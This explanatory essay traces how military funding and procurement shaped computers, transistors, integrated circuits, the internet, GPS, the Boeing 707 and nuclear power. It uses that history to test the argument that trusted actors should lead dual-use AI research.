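# The military origins of technical innovation, and whether trusted actors should lead dual-use AI research

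## What do "military origins", "dual use" and "trusted actor" mean, and how are they connected?

Armed forces have paid for, developed or bought early versions of many technologies that civilians now use. Nuclear power grew out of work on bombs and submarines. The US Army financed ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer, and the internet descends from a network that the US Defense Department set up in the late 1960s. Economists and historians have long studied this record to learn how far military spending drives technical progress. More recently, people have cited it in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some argue that dangerous research has often brought wide benefits, that somebody will build advanced AI in any case, and that developers known for responsible conduct should therefore build it first and set the standards for everyone else.

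That reasoning combines a claim about economic history with a judgement about who deserves trust. Its key terms are ambiguous, and some steps look stronger than they are because a term changes meaning during the argument.

### What "military origin" can mean

A technology may have a military origin because someone invented it for military use, because armed forces funded its development, or because they were its first large customers. Radar is an example of the first, since most of its developers wanted to detect enemy aircraft and ships. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, is a clearer case of military funding. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, the economist Vernon Ruttan (2006) describes how the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency funded it. Joseph Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, had in mind a system that let many people share one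 central computer over telephone lines, rather than a weapon.

The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon, shows how military purchasing can lead to innovation. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, it came from a company supplying a missile programme, not from a federal laboratory or a research grant. Tests of the company's parts showed that a tap as light as one from a pencil could shake loose specks of metal and cause a short. While fixing the fault, engineers at the company, Fairchild, found the first commercially practical way to make integrated circuits.

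A technology can fit several of these descriptions. The transistor, for example, began as a civilian invention but came to depend heavily on military money. Scientists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first working transistor in December 1947 while looking for better components for communication systems. Ruttan reports that by 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development, and that defence purchases still made up almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960.

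The difference affects what lesson we can draw from the history. Ruttan argues that military demand moved semiconductor firms quickly down their learning curve, meaning that they got better at designing and making parts as they made more of them. If that was the main contribution, the industry needed a large, early customer, and a civilian one could conceivably have filled that role, though perhaps more slowly. A civilian substitute is much harder to imagine where the work itself depended on military aims, as with the atomic bomb.

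Economists use *procurement* to mean government purchases of finished goods, as distinct from paying for research. A *spin-off* is a civilian product or industry that grows out of military research or purchasing. Ruttan's classic example is the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. *Spin-on* is the reverse, in which armed forces adopt technology that firms developed for civilian markets. *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century* (2020) uses biometrics and AI as its examples of spin-on.

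The microwave oven is a modest gain, and the larger claims concern *general-purpose technologies*. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg) defines these as technologies that many sectors use as an input, that have room to keep improving, and that make research in those sectors more productive as they improve. Its candidates include the steam engine and the computer. Ruttan studied six that he thinks owe a great deal to the US military: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many tasks, are becoming general-purpose technologies too, which makes the historical comparison appealing. If AI resembles the computer more than the microwave oven, its benefits should reach most of the economy, and its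 harms may spread the same way.

### Two senses of "dual use"

In export law, "dual use" describes things with both civilian and military applications. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the EAR are the US export regulations) defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications that also has applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's regulation, summarised in EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, covers software and technology as well as physical goods, and its list includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and navigation equipment. An item that isn't on the list still needs authorisation if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

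Biologists usually use "dual use" to describe research that can be used for both benefit and harm, and the harm may come from a small group as easily as from an army. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink Report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led its committee, noted the arms-control meaning but focused mainly on the concern that the same techniques could serve "human betterment" and bioterrorism. For instance, methods for weakening a live virus to make a vaccine can also have offensive applications.

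Whether a use is military or civilian doesn't determine whether it is beneficial or harmful. An army that develops a vaccine for its soldiers is using biology for a beneficial military purpose, while a swindler who writes fake letters with a language model is doing harm in civilian life. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) likewise argues that military use of robots is not necessarily misuse. The law does not keep the two distinctions entirely separate. The American definition mentions terrorism, and the European rules extend to surveillance tools that a government is likely to use for internal repression.

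The benefit-harm sense of "dual use" is too broad because it covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of kitchen knives, which account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, whether through malice or negligence. This definition excludes kitchen knives but includes dangerous pathogens and, they argue, research on powerful language models.

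AI is dual-use in both the civil-military and the benefit-harm sense. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) describes a civil-military example, a battlefield assistant from the US software company Palantir. In a demonstration video, Palantir connected a tuned version of an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI to real-time battlefield data, and the system generated possible courses of action. Trusilo and Danks know of no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model with conflict in mind. As an example of the benefit-harm sense, a model that helps a programmer write software can also help someone write code for a cyberattack, one of the misuses that Grinbaum and Adomaitis list.

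Governments usually had some means of controlling older dual-use technologies, or little to fear from them. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) compares AI with railways, which spread widely but were not destructive in themselves, and with nuclear technology, which is enormously destructive but fairly securely under government control. The paper describes AI as both widespread and potentially very destructive.

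Hickey adds that a foreign government has trouble telling whether a rival's AI programme is civilian or military, because developers could cheaply adapt a model for medical diagnosis to battlefield triage. A system's purpose can also change without military involvement. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of a flood-mapping system that may later support border surveillance. When people can tell so little about how a system will eventually be used, they start to ask about the character of whoever controls it.

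### Trusted by whom, to do what, on what evidence?

In this debate, a trusted actor is a developer, company or state that others have reason to expect will handle a dangerous technology responsibly. The term does not specify who trusts the actor, what they trust it to do, or what evidence they have.

Most philosophers who write about trust treat it as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with a neighbour you might trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Similarly, a government could trust an AI company to guard its models against theft but not to delay a profitable release, since a company with good security engineers may still be unwilling to lose money.

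Trust also depends on who is doing the trusting. The US government may regard an American developer as responsible, but the Chinese government has no particular reason to agree. EU export law specifies both which countries the EU trusts and what trade it permits with them. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's general authorisations allow exports of dual-use items to certain destinations, including Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, under certain conditions. Russia was also covered until 2022, when the EU withdrew that trust over the attack on Ukraine.

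The hardest part of judging whether an actor is trustworthy is finding evidence. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes being trusted from being trustworthy. Polls can show who is trusted. In a 2007 British survey, 90 percent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent said the same of journalists, but neither figure measures how truthful doctors and journalists are. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, O'Neill argues, because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. An outsider needs evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation that bears on the particular claim or commitment at issue. In complex institutions, that evidence is mostly indirect and comes from sources such as audits and inspections.

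Signing a treaty does not prove a state's good conduct, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a severe example. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the 1972 convention that banned these weapons. Biopreparat, a top-secret Soviet weapons programme under civilian cover, ran from the same year until at least 1992. The National Research Council estimates that the whole Soviet effort employed more than 60,000 people by the early 1990s.

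Philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katherine Hawley holds that trust requires a commitment. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you rely on the colleague, but you have no grounds to feel betrayed on a day when there are none. A company's public promise about AI safety is a commitment it can break. If a company has made no promise and is careful only because it fears losing customers, people can rely on that care only while the fear lasts.

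Checking up on someone can damage trust. A person who secretly follows a friend's car to make sure the friend drives straight home has arguably stopped trusting the friend, though a parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance has not. This is a small worry for dangerous technology, because governments want reactors to be safe whether or not inspectors feel trust toward the operators.

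### The argument, step by step

With the terms in place, the case for trusted actors runs like this:

1. Military research has brought large civilian benefits.
2. Someone will build advanced AI whatever any one actor does.
3. Whoever leads in a technology shapes its norms, meaning the shared expectations about acceptable conduct.
4. Outsiders can identify responsible actors, and those actors will stay responsible.
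5. Therefore responsible actors should lead the development of advanced AI.

Without the history, the argument is that somebody will build the dangerous technology anyway, so it is better if a responsible actor builds it. This is often called the replacement argument, and AI companies have made it on their own behalf.

Premise 1 is a reason not to refuse a whole line of research merely because the results could be dangerous, since a society that had refused in the 1940s might have waited longer for computers. But it doesn't show who should do dual-use research. The electronic computer would have been just as useful to banks and hospitals if a civilian agency had paid for ENIAC. And if the historical record did settle who should lead, it would favour defence ministries, whatever their reputation for responsibility.

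The historical evidence is also narrower than the premise. Mowery (2010), in *Military R&D and Innovation*, notes that most of the literature concerns the United States after 1945, and that the shortage of research on other NATO countries raises basic doubts about whether the American experience generalises. *Review article: Is war necessary for economic growth?* judges the research behind Ruttan's book too casual to support its conclusions. Ruttan himself expected military research to contribute less to American industry than it had in the previous half century.

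Premise 2 is about any *one* actor. It could be true of each company separately but false of all of them together, or of the governments that regulate them, much as one driver staying home won't clear a traffic jam, though a thousand might. It also leaves open when the technology will arrive, and a responsible developer who joins the field may lead to everyone having it sooner.

The history is only weak evidence for premise 3, because it shows early leaders setting technical standards, not norms of restraint. IBM's 360 family of computers, introduced in the mid-1960s, became the industry standard for the rest of that decade and the next. Other firms have commercial reasons to copy such a design or build around it, but following a norm of restraint would require them to give something up.

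Premise 4 combines a judgement about the present with a forecast. The difficulties O'Neill raises apply to the judgement, and audits or inspections could ease them somewhat. The forecast is harder to support, because a developer that takes the lead gains investors, rivals and government customers that it did not have when it earned its reputation.

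## Which civilian technologies came from military research, and how did they cross over?

The claim that military research has brought large civilian benefits rests mostly on a handful of American cases from the 1940s to the 1990s, and these technologies reached civilians in different ways. The Army paid a university to build ENIAC. The Air Force was one of the first customers for the integrated circuit, though the Army had not paid for its invention. Boeing used a tanker contract to finance the design of an airliner, and the Defense Department explicitly decided to open the internet and the GPS signal to civilians. Ruttan collected most of these histories in one book. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, covers the same ground for electronics and gives more weight to policies outside defence, such as antitrust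 law.

### Research funding: ENIAC and SAGE

During the Second World War the Army's Ballistics Research Laboratory needed firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim and took enormous labour to calculate. The laboratory paid John Mauchly and Presper Eckert at the University of Pennsylvania to build an electronic machine, ENIAC, against the advice of the country's computing experts. ENIAC worked more than a thousand times faster than any electromechanical calculator, and its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. It had no immediate commercial use, and its operators had to rewire it for each new problem.

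Later computers followed the design of ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, which held its instructions in memory so that users could change the program without rewiring the machine. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the team from 1944, wrote a report on the idea. The report circulated so widely that Army patent lawyers ruled the basic concepts unpatentable, which left other builders free to use them.

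The Army wanted knowledge of ENIAC to spread, and at a meeting in October 1945 its ballistics laboratory proposed to declassify how the machine worked as soon as it was running. Mowery contrasts this approach with that of the British and Soviet armed forces, and suggests that the Americans expected to need a large computing industry and research base. Britain had an electronic codebreaking machine, Colossus, during the war but kept it secret until the 1970s, so British manufacturers could not openly build on it.

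At least nineteen government-funded projects produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955. From 1949 to 1959, federal money covered 59 percent of computer research spending at seven large firms, including IBM and General Electric. Even so, IBM was cautious about entering the market, and began its "Defense Calculator" during the Korean War only after government agencies and defence firms had signed letters of intent. Many withdrew when IBM announced a rent of $15,000 a month, but the company went ahead. In 1953 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory received the first machine installed outside IBM's own premises.

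IBM learned much more from SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air-defence system. SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had started as a flight simulator for the Navy. By 1950 the Navy wanted to cut the project's funding. That January George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, happened to visit the laboratory and saw a use for the machine. The Air Force then took over most of the cost. SAGE was designed so that radar stations would send data over telephone lines to command centres, where computers would detect hostile aircraft, choose interceptors and work out the paths of anti-aircraft missiles. The MIT team considered five manufacturers and chose IBM, which built 54 computers for the system.

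The SAGE air-defence system had to give answers while aircraft were still in flight, but most computers of the early 1950s processed jobs in batches. IBM and MIT therefore had to work out how to connect computers over telephone lines and let many operators use one machine at the same time through keyboards and screens. They also learned to mass-produce magnetic core memory cheaply and reliably, which one historian whom Ruttan cites considers the innovation that did most to make such computers commercially practical. IBM built most of these advances into the 7090, its first fully transistorised computer. It also drew on its SAGE experience when it developed the SABRE reservation system with American Airlines. Booking clerks, much like radar operators, worked in many different places and needed immediate answers from one central record.

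Some of the knowledge crossed over when people changed jobs. The RAND Corporation, an Air Force research contractor, set up a division to write most of SAGE's software, and in 1956 the division became a separate company. Air Force pay scales limited the salaries it could offer, so it encouraged its programmers to take jobs elsewhere. In the early 1980s, one of those programmers guessed that a large data-processing project of the 1970s probably had at least one SAGE veteran.

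Military money did not guarantee commercial success. Remington Rand bought Eckert and Mauchly's company and a firm founded by Navy codebreaking engineers, which gave it a significant share of the country's computer engineers. Its lack of interest in selling computers to businesses disappointed both groups. Mowery attributes IBM's dominance by the late 1950s partly to its decades of experience making and marketing office machines.

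### Early purchasing: transistors and integrated circuits

Bell Laboratories invented the transistor with its own money, but its managers worried that the armed forces would classify it. In June 1948 they privately demonstrated it to senior military researchers, partly to find out whether the military would do so. The visitors did not ask for secrecy, and the armed forces later helped publicise the device. In September 1951, 139 industry representatives, 121 military personnel and 41 university scientists attended a symposium at Bell, and the military paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings.

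Antitrust law also helped the transistor spread. The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1949, and the company was reluctant to attract attention by charging high licence fees. Under the 1956 settlement, it licensed its semiconductor patents to any applicant at nominal rates.

For the integrated circuit, the armed forces were much better customers than research sponsors. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) describes several military programmes of the 1950s for making electronics smaller. The Army spent $26 million on one called Micromodule, and the Air Force pursued an approach it called molecular electronics. The integrated circuit fitted none of them. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the government was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild independently found a version that factories could mass-produce. Mowery compares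 the prospect of big military contracts to a prize that led Texas Instruments to risk its own money. As a buyer, the government could wait to see which approach worked.

Early integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Their low weight and power consumption justified the price in a missile or a spacecraft. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for Apollo would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. IBM, then the largest private customer of the major semiconductor firms, decided against them for its System/360 computers, according to Slomovic. Ruttan writes that the 360 did use them. If Slomovic is right, Ruttan's account dates large-scale commercial demand too early.

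History of Computer Communications, an online history, gives yearly figures for American shipments of integrated circuits. The last column adds up all shipments since 1962:

| Year | Bought by government ($ million) | Bought by others ($ million) | Government share | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% | 20 |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% | 61 |
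| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% | 140 |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% | 288 |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% | 516 |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% | 828 |

Government purchases rose almost thirtyfold over these years. Their share fell because other customers went from buying nothing in 1962 to spending $197 million in 1968.

The learning curve explains much of this change. Mowery cites an estimate that every doubling of cumulative output cut the production cost of early semiconductor devices by 20 to 30 percent. If the cost falls by a fraction *r* with each doubling, then after *n* doublings it is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> of its starting value. Shipments from 1962 to 1968 add up to $828 million, about 207 times the 1962 figure, or roughly 7.7 doublings. A circuit that cost $100 to make in 1962 would then cost about $18 in 1968 if *r* is 20 percent, and about $6 if it is 30 percent. The true fall was probably larger,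 because prices were dropping, so the number of circuits grew faster than the dollar totals.

Almost four of those doublings came by the end of 1964, when the government had bought $54 million of the $61 million shipped. On the same assumptions, production costs had fallen by at least 58 to 75 percent before commercial buyers made up much of the market. Prices in the trade press are consistent with this estimate. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many components had at first cost more than $100, while manufacturers could now buy a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar.

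The exact shares are uncertain. Mowery gives the government 55 percent of the market in 1965 rather than 72 percent, and Electronics World put military sales at about 65 percent in 1964. In all three sources, the government was the only customer at the start and its share then fell quickly. "Government" includes NASA, a civilian agency, so a civilian programme could also be the first customer if it was well funded and demanding enough. Apollo, however, owed its budget largely to the Cold War.

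These figures cast doubt on Ruttan's statement that defence buyers took almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales in 1960. Integrated circuits were not yet on the market, so his figure must refer to transistors and other single devices. For those, about half is a safer figure. Slomovic reports government purchases of $258 million out of $542 million, or 48 percent, and an industry estimate that military and aerospace uses took 50 percent. Ruttan gives no source for his figure. He may have counted all computers as defence-related, since the same industry estimate assigns them another 30 percent, but businesses were buying many computers by then.

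Military purchasing also spread knowledge between competitors. If a missile depended on a component that only one company made, a production problem at that company could delay the whole programme. The services therefore required a "second source", another American manufacturer that could make an identical part. To comply, a firm had to give a rival its designs and enough of its production know-how for the copies to match.

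The American armed services were also willing to buy from new firms. In 1959, newcomers such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. European defence ministries mostly gave both research money and orders to established suppliers.

### Shared design costs: the Boeing 707

Airlines benefited from military spending on jet engines well before Boeing designed a jet airliner. Ruttan (2005) recounts in *Military Procurement and Technology Development* that the Army Air Force paid for the first American jet engines during the Second World War, with technical help from Britain. The engines used a lot of fuel and needed frequent replacement. Manufacturers and the military spent more than a decade improving them before they were efficient enough for American airlines, which had to cover their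 costs from fares.

Boeing's engineers began to consider a commercial jet in the late 1940s, but the company doubted that early sales would repay the cost of development. The Air Force, meanwhile, needed a jet tanker to refuel its B-52 bombers in flight. Both aircraft had to carry heavy loads long distances at high speed, so much of the engineering for one could serve the other. In Ruttan's account, the tanker contract solved Boeing's financing problem, and the resulting 707 set the standard for later jet airliners.

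In 1965 Boeing lost a contract for a large military transport to Lockheed. It used its rejected design as the starting point for its next big success, the 747 wide-bodied airliner.

Sharing costs in this way depends on military and civilian needs being similar. It also has more effect on which company builds the product than on whether anyone does. The British Comet carried airline passengers in the early 1950s, before the 707 entered service, although it too relied on engine technology that governments had developed for war.

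### Deliberate opening: ARPANET and GPS

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, wanted communications that could withstand an attack. He proposed breaking messages into small blocks that could take different routes through a network, a method now called packet switching. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory made a similar proposal in the mid-1960s. The popular story that the Defense Department built ARPANET so that military communications would survive a nuclear war comes from confusing the network with Baran's earlier research.

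ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was paying for computers at universities and companies across the country and wanted to save money by letting researchers share them. In 1966 it hired Lawrence Roberts to link the machines at seventeen centres. Several university researchers resisted, but they depended on ARPA's money, so Roberts could insist. In 1969 Bolt, Beranek and Newman, an engineering firm in Massachusetts, finished the first of the small computers that routed packets of data through the network, and Roberts demonstrated the network publicly in October 1972.

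The Defense Department's next steps are hard to square with the nuclear-war story. Ruttan reports that ARPA soon looked for someone to take the network over and failed to interest the telephone company AT&T, to which officials would hardly have offered a system for fighting a nuclear war. In 1975 ARPA handed operations to the Defense Communications Agency, which at first planned to dismantle ARPANET once a new, exclusively military message network was ready.

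The communications agency changed its mind about closing the network, but it worried about unauthorised users. In 1982 it decided to move military operations to a separate encrypted network, MILNET, and leave ARPANET to researchers. It also set up a $20 million fund to support the transition, and by 1990 the internet was available for almost every computer on the American market. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, built the high-capacity network that replaced ARPANET. Officials concluded that they could fully accommodate commercial users only by privatising the network, and they had largely done so by the mid-1990s. The 1982 split had made this much easier, because the armed forces no longer ran their operations on the network that civilians wanted.

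The armed forces kept control of GPS and opened only its signal to civilians. The services wanted better navigation for ships and aircraft and more accurate weapons, and in 1972 the Air Force took charge of a single system for all the services and for civilian users. It launched the first experimental satellites in 1978. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had entered Soviet airspace in September 1983, the US government approved GPS for navigation on commercial aircraft.

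GPS satellites sent separate military and civilian signals, and the Defense Department deliberately made the civilian one less accurate until 2000, when President Clinton ended the practice. Civilians still found many uses for GPS. By the mid-1990s, farmers were using it to plant and fertilise particular parts of a field, and railways and hauliers to track trains and trucks.

The United States could degrade the GPS signal, which gave other governments a reason to build their own systems. In March 2003 the European Union decided to go ahead with Galileo, an independent satellite system, for strategic and commercial reasons. European users had benefited from American military technology for years, but their governments did not want to depend on American decisions about it.

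Privatisation can also restrict access. In 1985 a private company took over Landsat, a civilian programme that photographs the Earth from space, and raised the price of an image from $400 to $4,000. Most academic users could no longer afford the images, and in 1992 Congress repealed the law that had authorised the privatisation.

### What the cases share, and what would have come anyway

In all these cases a government bought or funded something before commercial customers would have paid as much for it. Civilians benefited on a large scale only when the knowledge or the service also left military control. Von Neumann's report, AT&T's cheap licences, second sourcing and the turnover of SAGE programmers all had that effect, though not all of them were defence policies. Ruttan finds that a discovery or invention took roughly fifteen to thirty years to become a commercially viable product.

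Military buyers also had the most influence while they made up a large part of the market. The Defense Department required the general-purpose computers it bought to support the programming language COBOL, and helped make COBOL a standard in business. When the department introduced the language Ada in 1984, commercial software developers largely ignored it.

To judge how much difference the military made, Ruttan imagines a world in which the Second World War and the Cold War had no effect on commercial technology. The table compares his dates for that world with those in his chronology.

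| Development | What happened | Ruttan's estimate without military support |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial electronic computer | 1952 | 1960 |
| Integrated circuit | 1958 | 1968 |
| Computer for routing network messages | 1969 | 1992 |
| Internet browser | 1990 | 2002 |

Ruttan admits that the timing is subjective. Two historians he cites, Paul Edwards and Kenneth Flamm, likewise argue that military support brought modern computing forward by at least a decade. None of the three suggests that computers would never have appeared without it, and there is good evidence of early civilian work. The physicist John Atanasoff demonstrated a small electronic computer at Iowa State University in 1940, and office-machine companies already had customers who had a lot of arithmetic to do.

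The transistor may have depended more on military research than Ruttan's exercise implies. He keeps its invention date at 1947, reasonably, because Bell Laboratories wanted it for telephone exchanges. But Mowery points out that Bell's scientists built on wartime radar research into materials such as germanium. Their closest rivals, at Purdue University, had Army funding, and an Army official thought they were probably only six months behind. The transistor would therefore have arrived almost as soon without Bell, but the absence of wartime research might have delayed it by some years.

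Ruttan's estimate of a long delay for computer networks is plausible for a different reason. Davies had the idea of packet switching in a civilian laboratory, so the idea did not depend on ARPA. But a national network was expensive to build and worth little until many computers had joined. ARPA could pay for it and press the centres it funded to connect. Ruttan thinks no other organisation was ready to support the work on that scale.

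GPS is the hardest of these systems to imagine as a purely commercial project. A private company would have had little reason to build it, because it would have had to pay for a whole constellation of satellites before selling anything to drivers or farmers. The rockets that launched the satellites also came from military missile programmes. A civilian government agency might have built such a system eventually. Ruttan makes a stronger claim only about nuclear power, which he believes would not have been developed at all without military research and purchasing.

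## How did nuclear power grow out of weapons work?

If Ruttan is right that nuclear power depended on the military, no other civilian technology owes more to the armed forces. The US Navy also influenced which type of reactor most power companies bought. In the other direction, some governments used help they received with civilian reactors to build bombs.

### From plutonium to submarines

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, as part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The project then built much larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei and keep the chain reaction going. Others enter nuclei of uranium-238, the much more common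 form of uranium, and those nuclei then turn into plutonium. The project wanted only the plutonium, so it used water from the Columbia River to carry the heat away.

In 1946, after a political fight over civilian control, Congress put the programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The law made all information about nuclear technology secret unless the government declassified it, and only the AEC could own reactor fuel (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, *Innovation Pathway Study*, 2016). Uranium was also scarce, and weapons took almost all of it until prospectors found large deposits in the American West in the early 1950s (Duncan, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, 1990). This complicates Ruttan's claim, because the government paid for the research but also kept private companies out of the field.

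The Navy could use the heat to power submarines. Submarines of the Second World War ran on diesel engines at the surface and on batteries under water, because the engines needed air. In the foreword to Duncan's book, a former submarine commander recalls being almost stationary during depth-charge attacks. According to Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Navy was also trying to run diesel engines under water, using either a snorkel that drew air from the surface or oxygen stored in cylinders. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine could stay submerged at full speed until its fuel ran out.

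In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and a few other engineers to the AEC's future laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn nuclear technology. Rickover was impressed by the scientists' achievements but startled by how little they knew about making machinery safe and reliable. He later ran the naval reactor programme for more than thirty years. By 1949 he had narrowed the choice to two designs, a water-cooled reactor for Westinghouse to develop and a sodium-cooled one for General Electric (GE).

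On 31 May 1953, a prototype of the Westinghouse reactor, built in the Idaho desert, became the first reactor to produce enough power to drive machinery. The next month it ran at full power on a simulated Atlantic crossing. The Navy put a sodium-cooled reactor in only one submarine, *Seawolf*, and after a few years replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one.

### How a light-water reactor works

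Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Reactors also need a coolant to carry away the heat. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water is both the moderator and the coolant. It is called "light" to distinguish it from heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron.

There are two main types of water-cooled reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, the kind Rickover chose, high pressure stops the water in the core from boiling. This hot water heats a second loop of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. A boiling-water reactor, which GE later sold to power companies, lets the water boil in the core and sends the steam straight to the turbine.

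Reactors that use ordinary water need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. The water absorbs some of the neutrons, and natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, too little to keep a chain reaction going under those conditions. The United States could supply enriched uranium because it had built enrichment plants for the bomb. Graphite and heavy water absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium, which made them attractive to countries without enrichment plants.

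Water suited submarine reactors well. It slows neutrons over a short distance, which allows a compact core, and it also shielded the crew from radiation, as Rofer notes in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015). If the water escapes, the chain reaction stops because the water no longer slows the neutrons. But the fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay and can melt without cooling.

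### Shippingport

The first large American nuclear power station began as a plan for an aircraft carrier. The Eisenhower administration cut the Navy's carrier reactor from the budget in 1953, but the president was willing to reconsider if it became a civilian project. According to Duncan, the AEC assigned the power station to Rickover that June, six months before Eisenhower's speech on peaceful nuclear energy, though Rofer presents the station as a response to that speech.

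Many of the AEC's own reactor staff opposed the decision. They thought the design wasted scarce uranium-235 and that the plant would be too small to matter economically. They also feared that building it for international prestige would distort the development of civilian reactors, and that Rickover would leave industry little say.

The station was built at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Duquesne Light, a local power company, provided the site and the turbine and contributed $5 million towards the reactor, which the AEC owned. The most difficult technical problem was the natural uranium in part of the fuel, which had to last for years in hot water. Test samples of the preferred alloy corroded badly. In April 1955 Rickover switched to uranium dioxide, partly because it had already combined with oxygen, as iron does when it rusts. The fuel worked well, and the civilian industry widely adopted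 it.

Rickover also delayed the first delivery of electricity until Duquesne agreed to have a government representative in the control room with authority to shut the reactor down. That arrangement lasted about 25 years. Shippingport reached its full output of 60 megawatts on 23 December 1957. A small Soviet station at Obninsk had produced civilian electricity since 1954. Britain's Calder Hall had supplied the national grid since 1956 but also made plutonium for weapons. Duncan therefore calls Shippingport the first full-scale plant built solely to advance civilian nuclear power.

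John McCone, who became chairman of the AEC in 1958, admired the work but thought Rickover's methods too elaborate and expensive for civilian industry. Duncan's official history is generally favourable to Rickover, which makes its account of McCone's doubts more credible. Companies could copy the fuel for commercial reasons, but a second person with the power to stop the plant added to their expenses.

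### How light water won the market

A 1954 law allowed companies to own reactors under licence, and the AEC then helped power companies build demonstration plants of several types. Westinghouse and GE still wouldn't sell commercial reactors without protection against the cost of an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped an owner's liability, with the government paying damages above the cap. Using the lowest estimate they cite, Gillespie and colleagues calculate that this protection was worth about $14 billion up to 2005, slightly more than the $12.7 billion the AEC is known to have spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972. Other estimates are several times higher, mainly because nobody knows how often to expect a very costly accident.

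In 1963 GE offered to build a complete station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. According to Cowan, the promised cost of electricity was 60 percent below what the AEC had quoted the year before. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The companies lost a lot of money on the fourteen plants they sold this way, and stopped offering fixed prices in 1966. By then power companies were convinced, and they ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price over the next year and a half.

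Power companies were buying light-water reactors largely on trust. In 1968 the largest one with at least a year's operating experience had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to have a capacity of 926 megawatts. About 45 American power companies had ordered or built nuclear plants before the Oyster Creek plant began commercial operation in late 1969.

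### Did the Navy lock in an inferior design?

Cowan, an economist, argues that light water won mainly because the Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily. The argument relies on *increasing returns*, which arise when each use of a technology makes the next one more attractive. Builders learn from experience, and buyers feel safer with a design that others have already tried. This can lead to what economists call *lock-in*, where one technology's early lead grows until its competitor drops out, even if the competitor would have been better with the same investment.

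Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first nuclear plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and that completing a second lowered it by a further 4 percent. A third plant would therefore cost about 84 percent (0.88 × 0.96) of what the first had cost. A rival design with no plants built would need to be inherently about 16 percent cheaper to match it. But the gains shrink quickly, so learning by builders would protect light water only against designs that were slightly better.

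Uncertainty can strengthen a leading technology's position. Cowan draws on a problem from probability theory in which a gambler plays a slot machine with several arms, each with a different chance of paying out. The gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it, so may sensibly settle on one that has paid reasonably well and never find out that another was better. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33, so it had already tried the light-water design many times.

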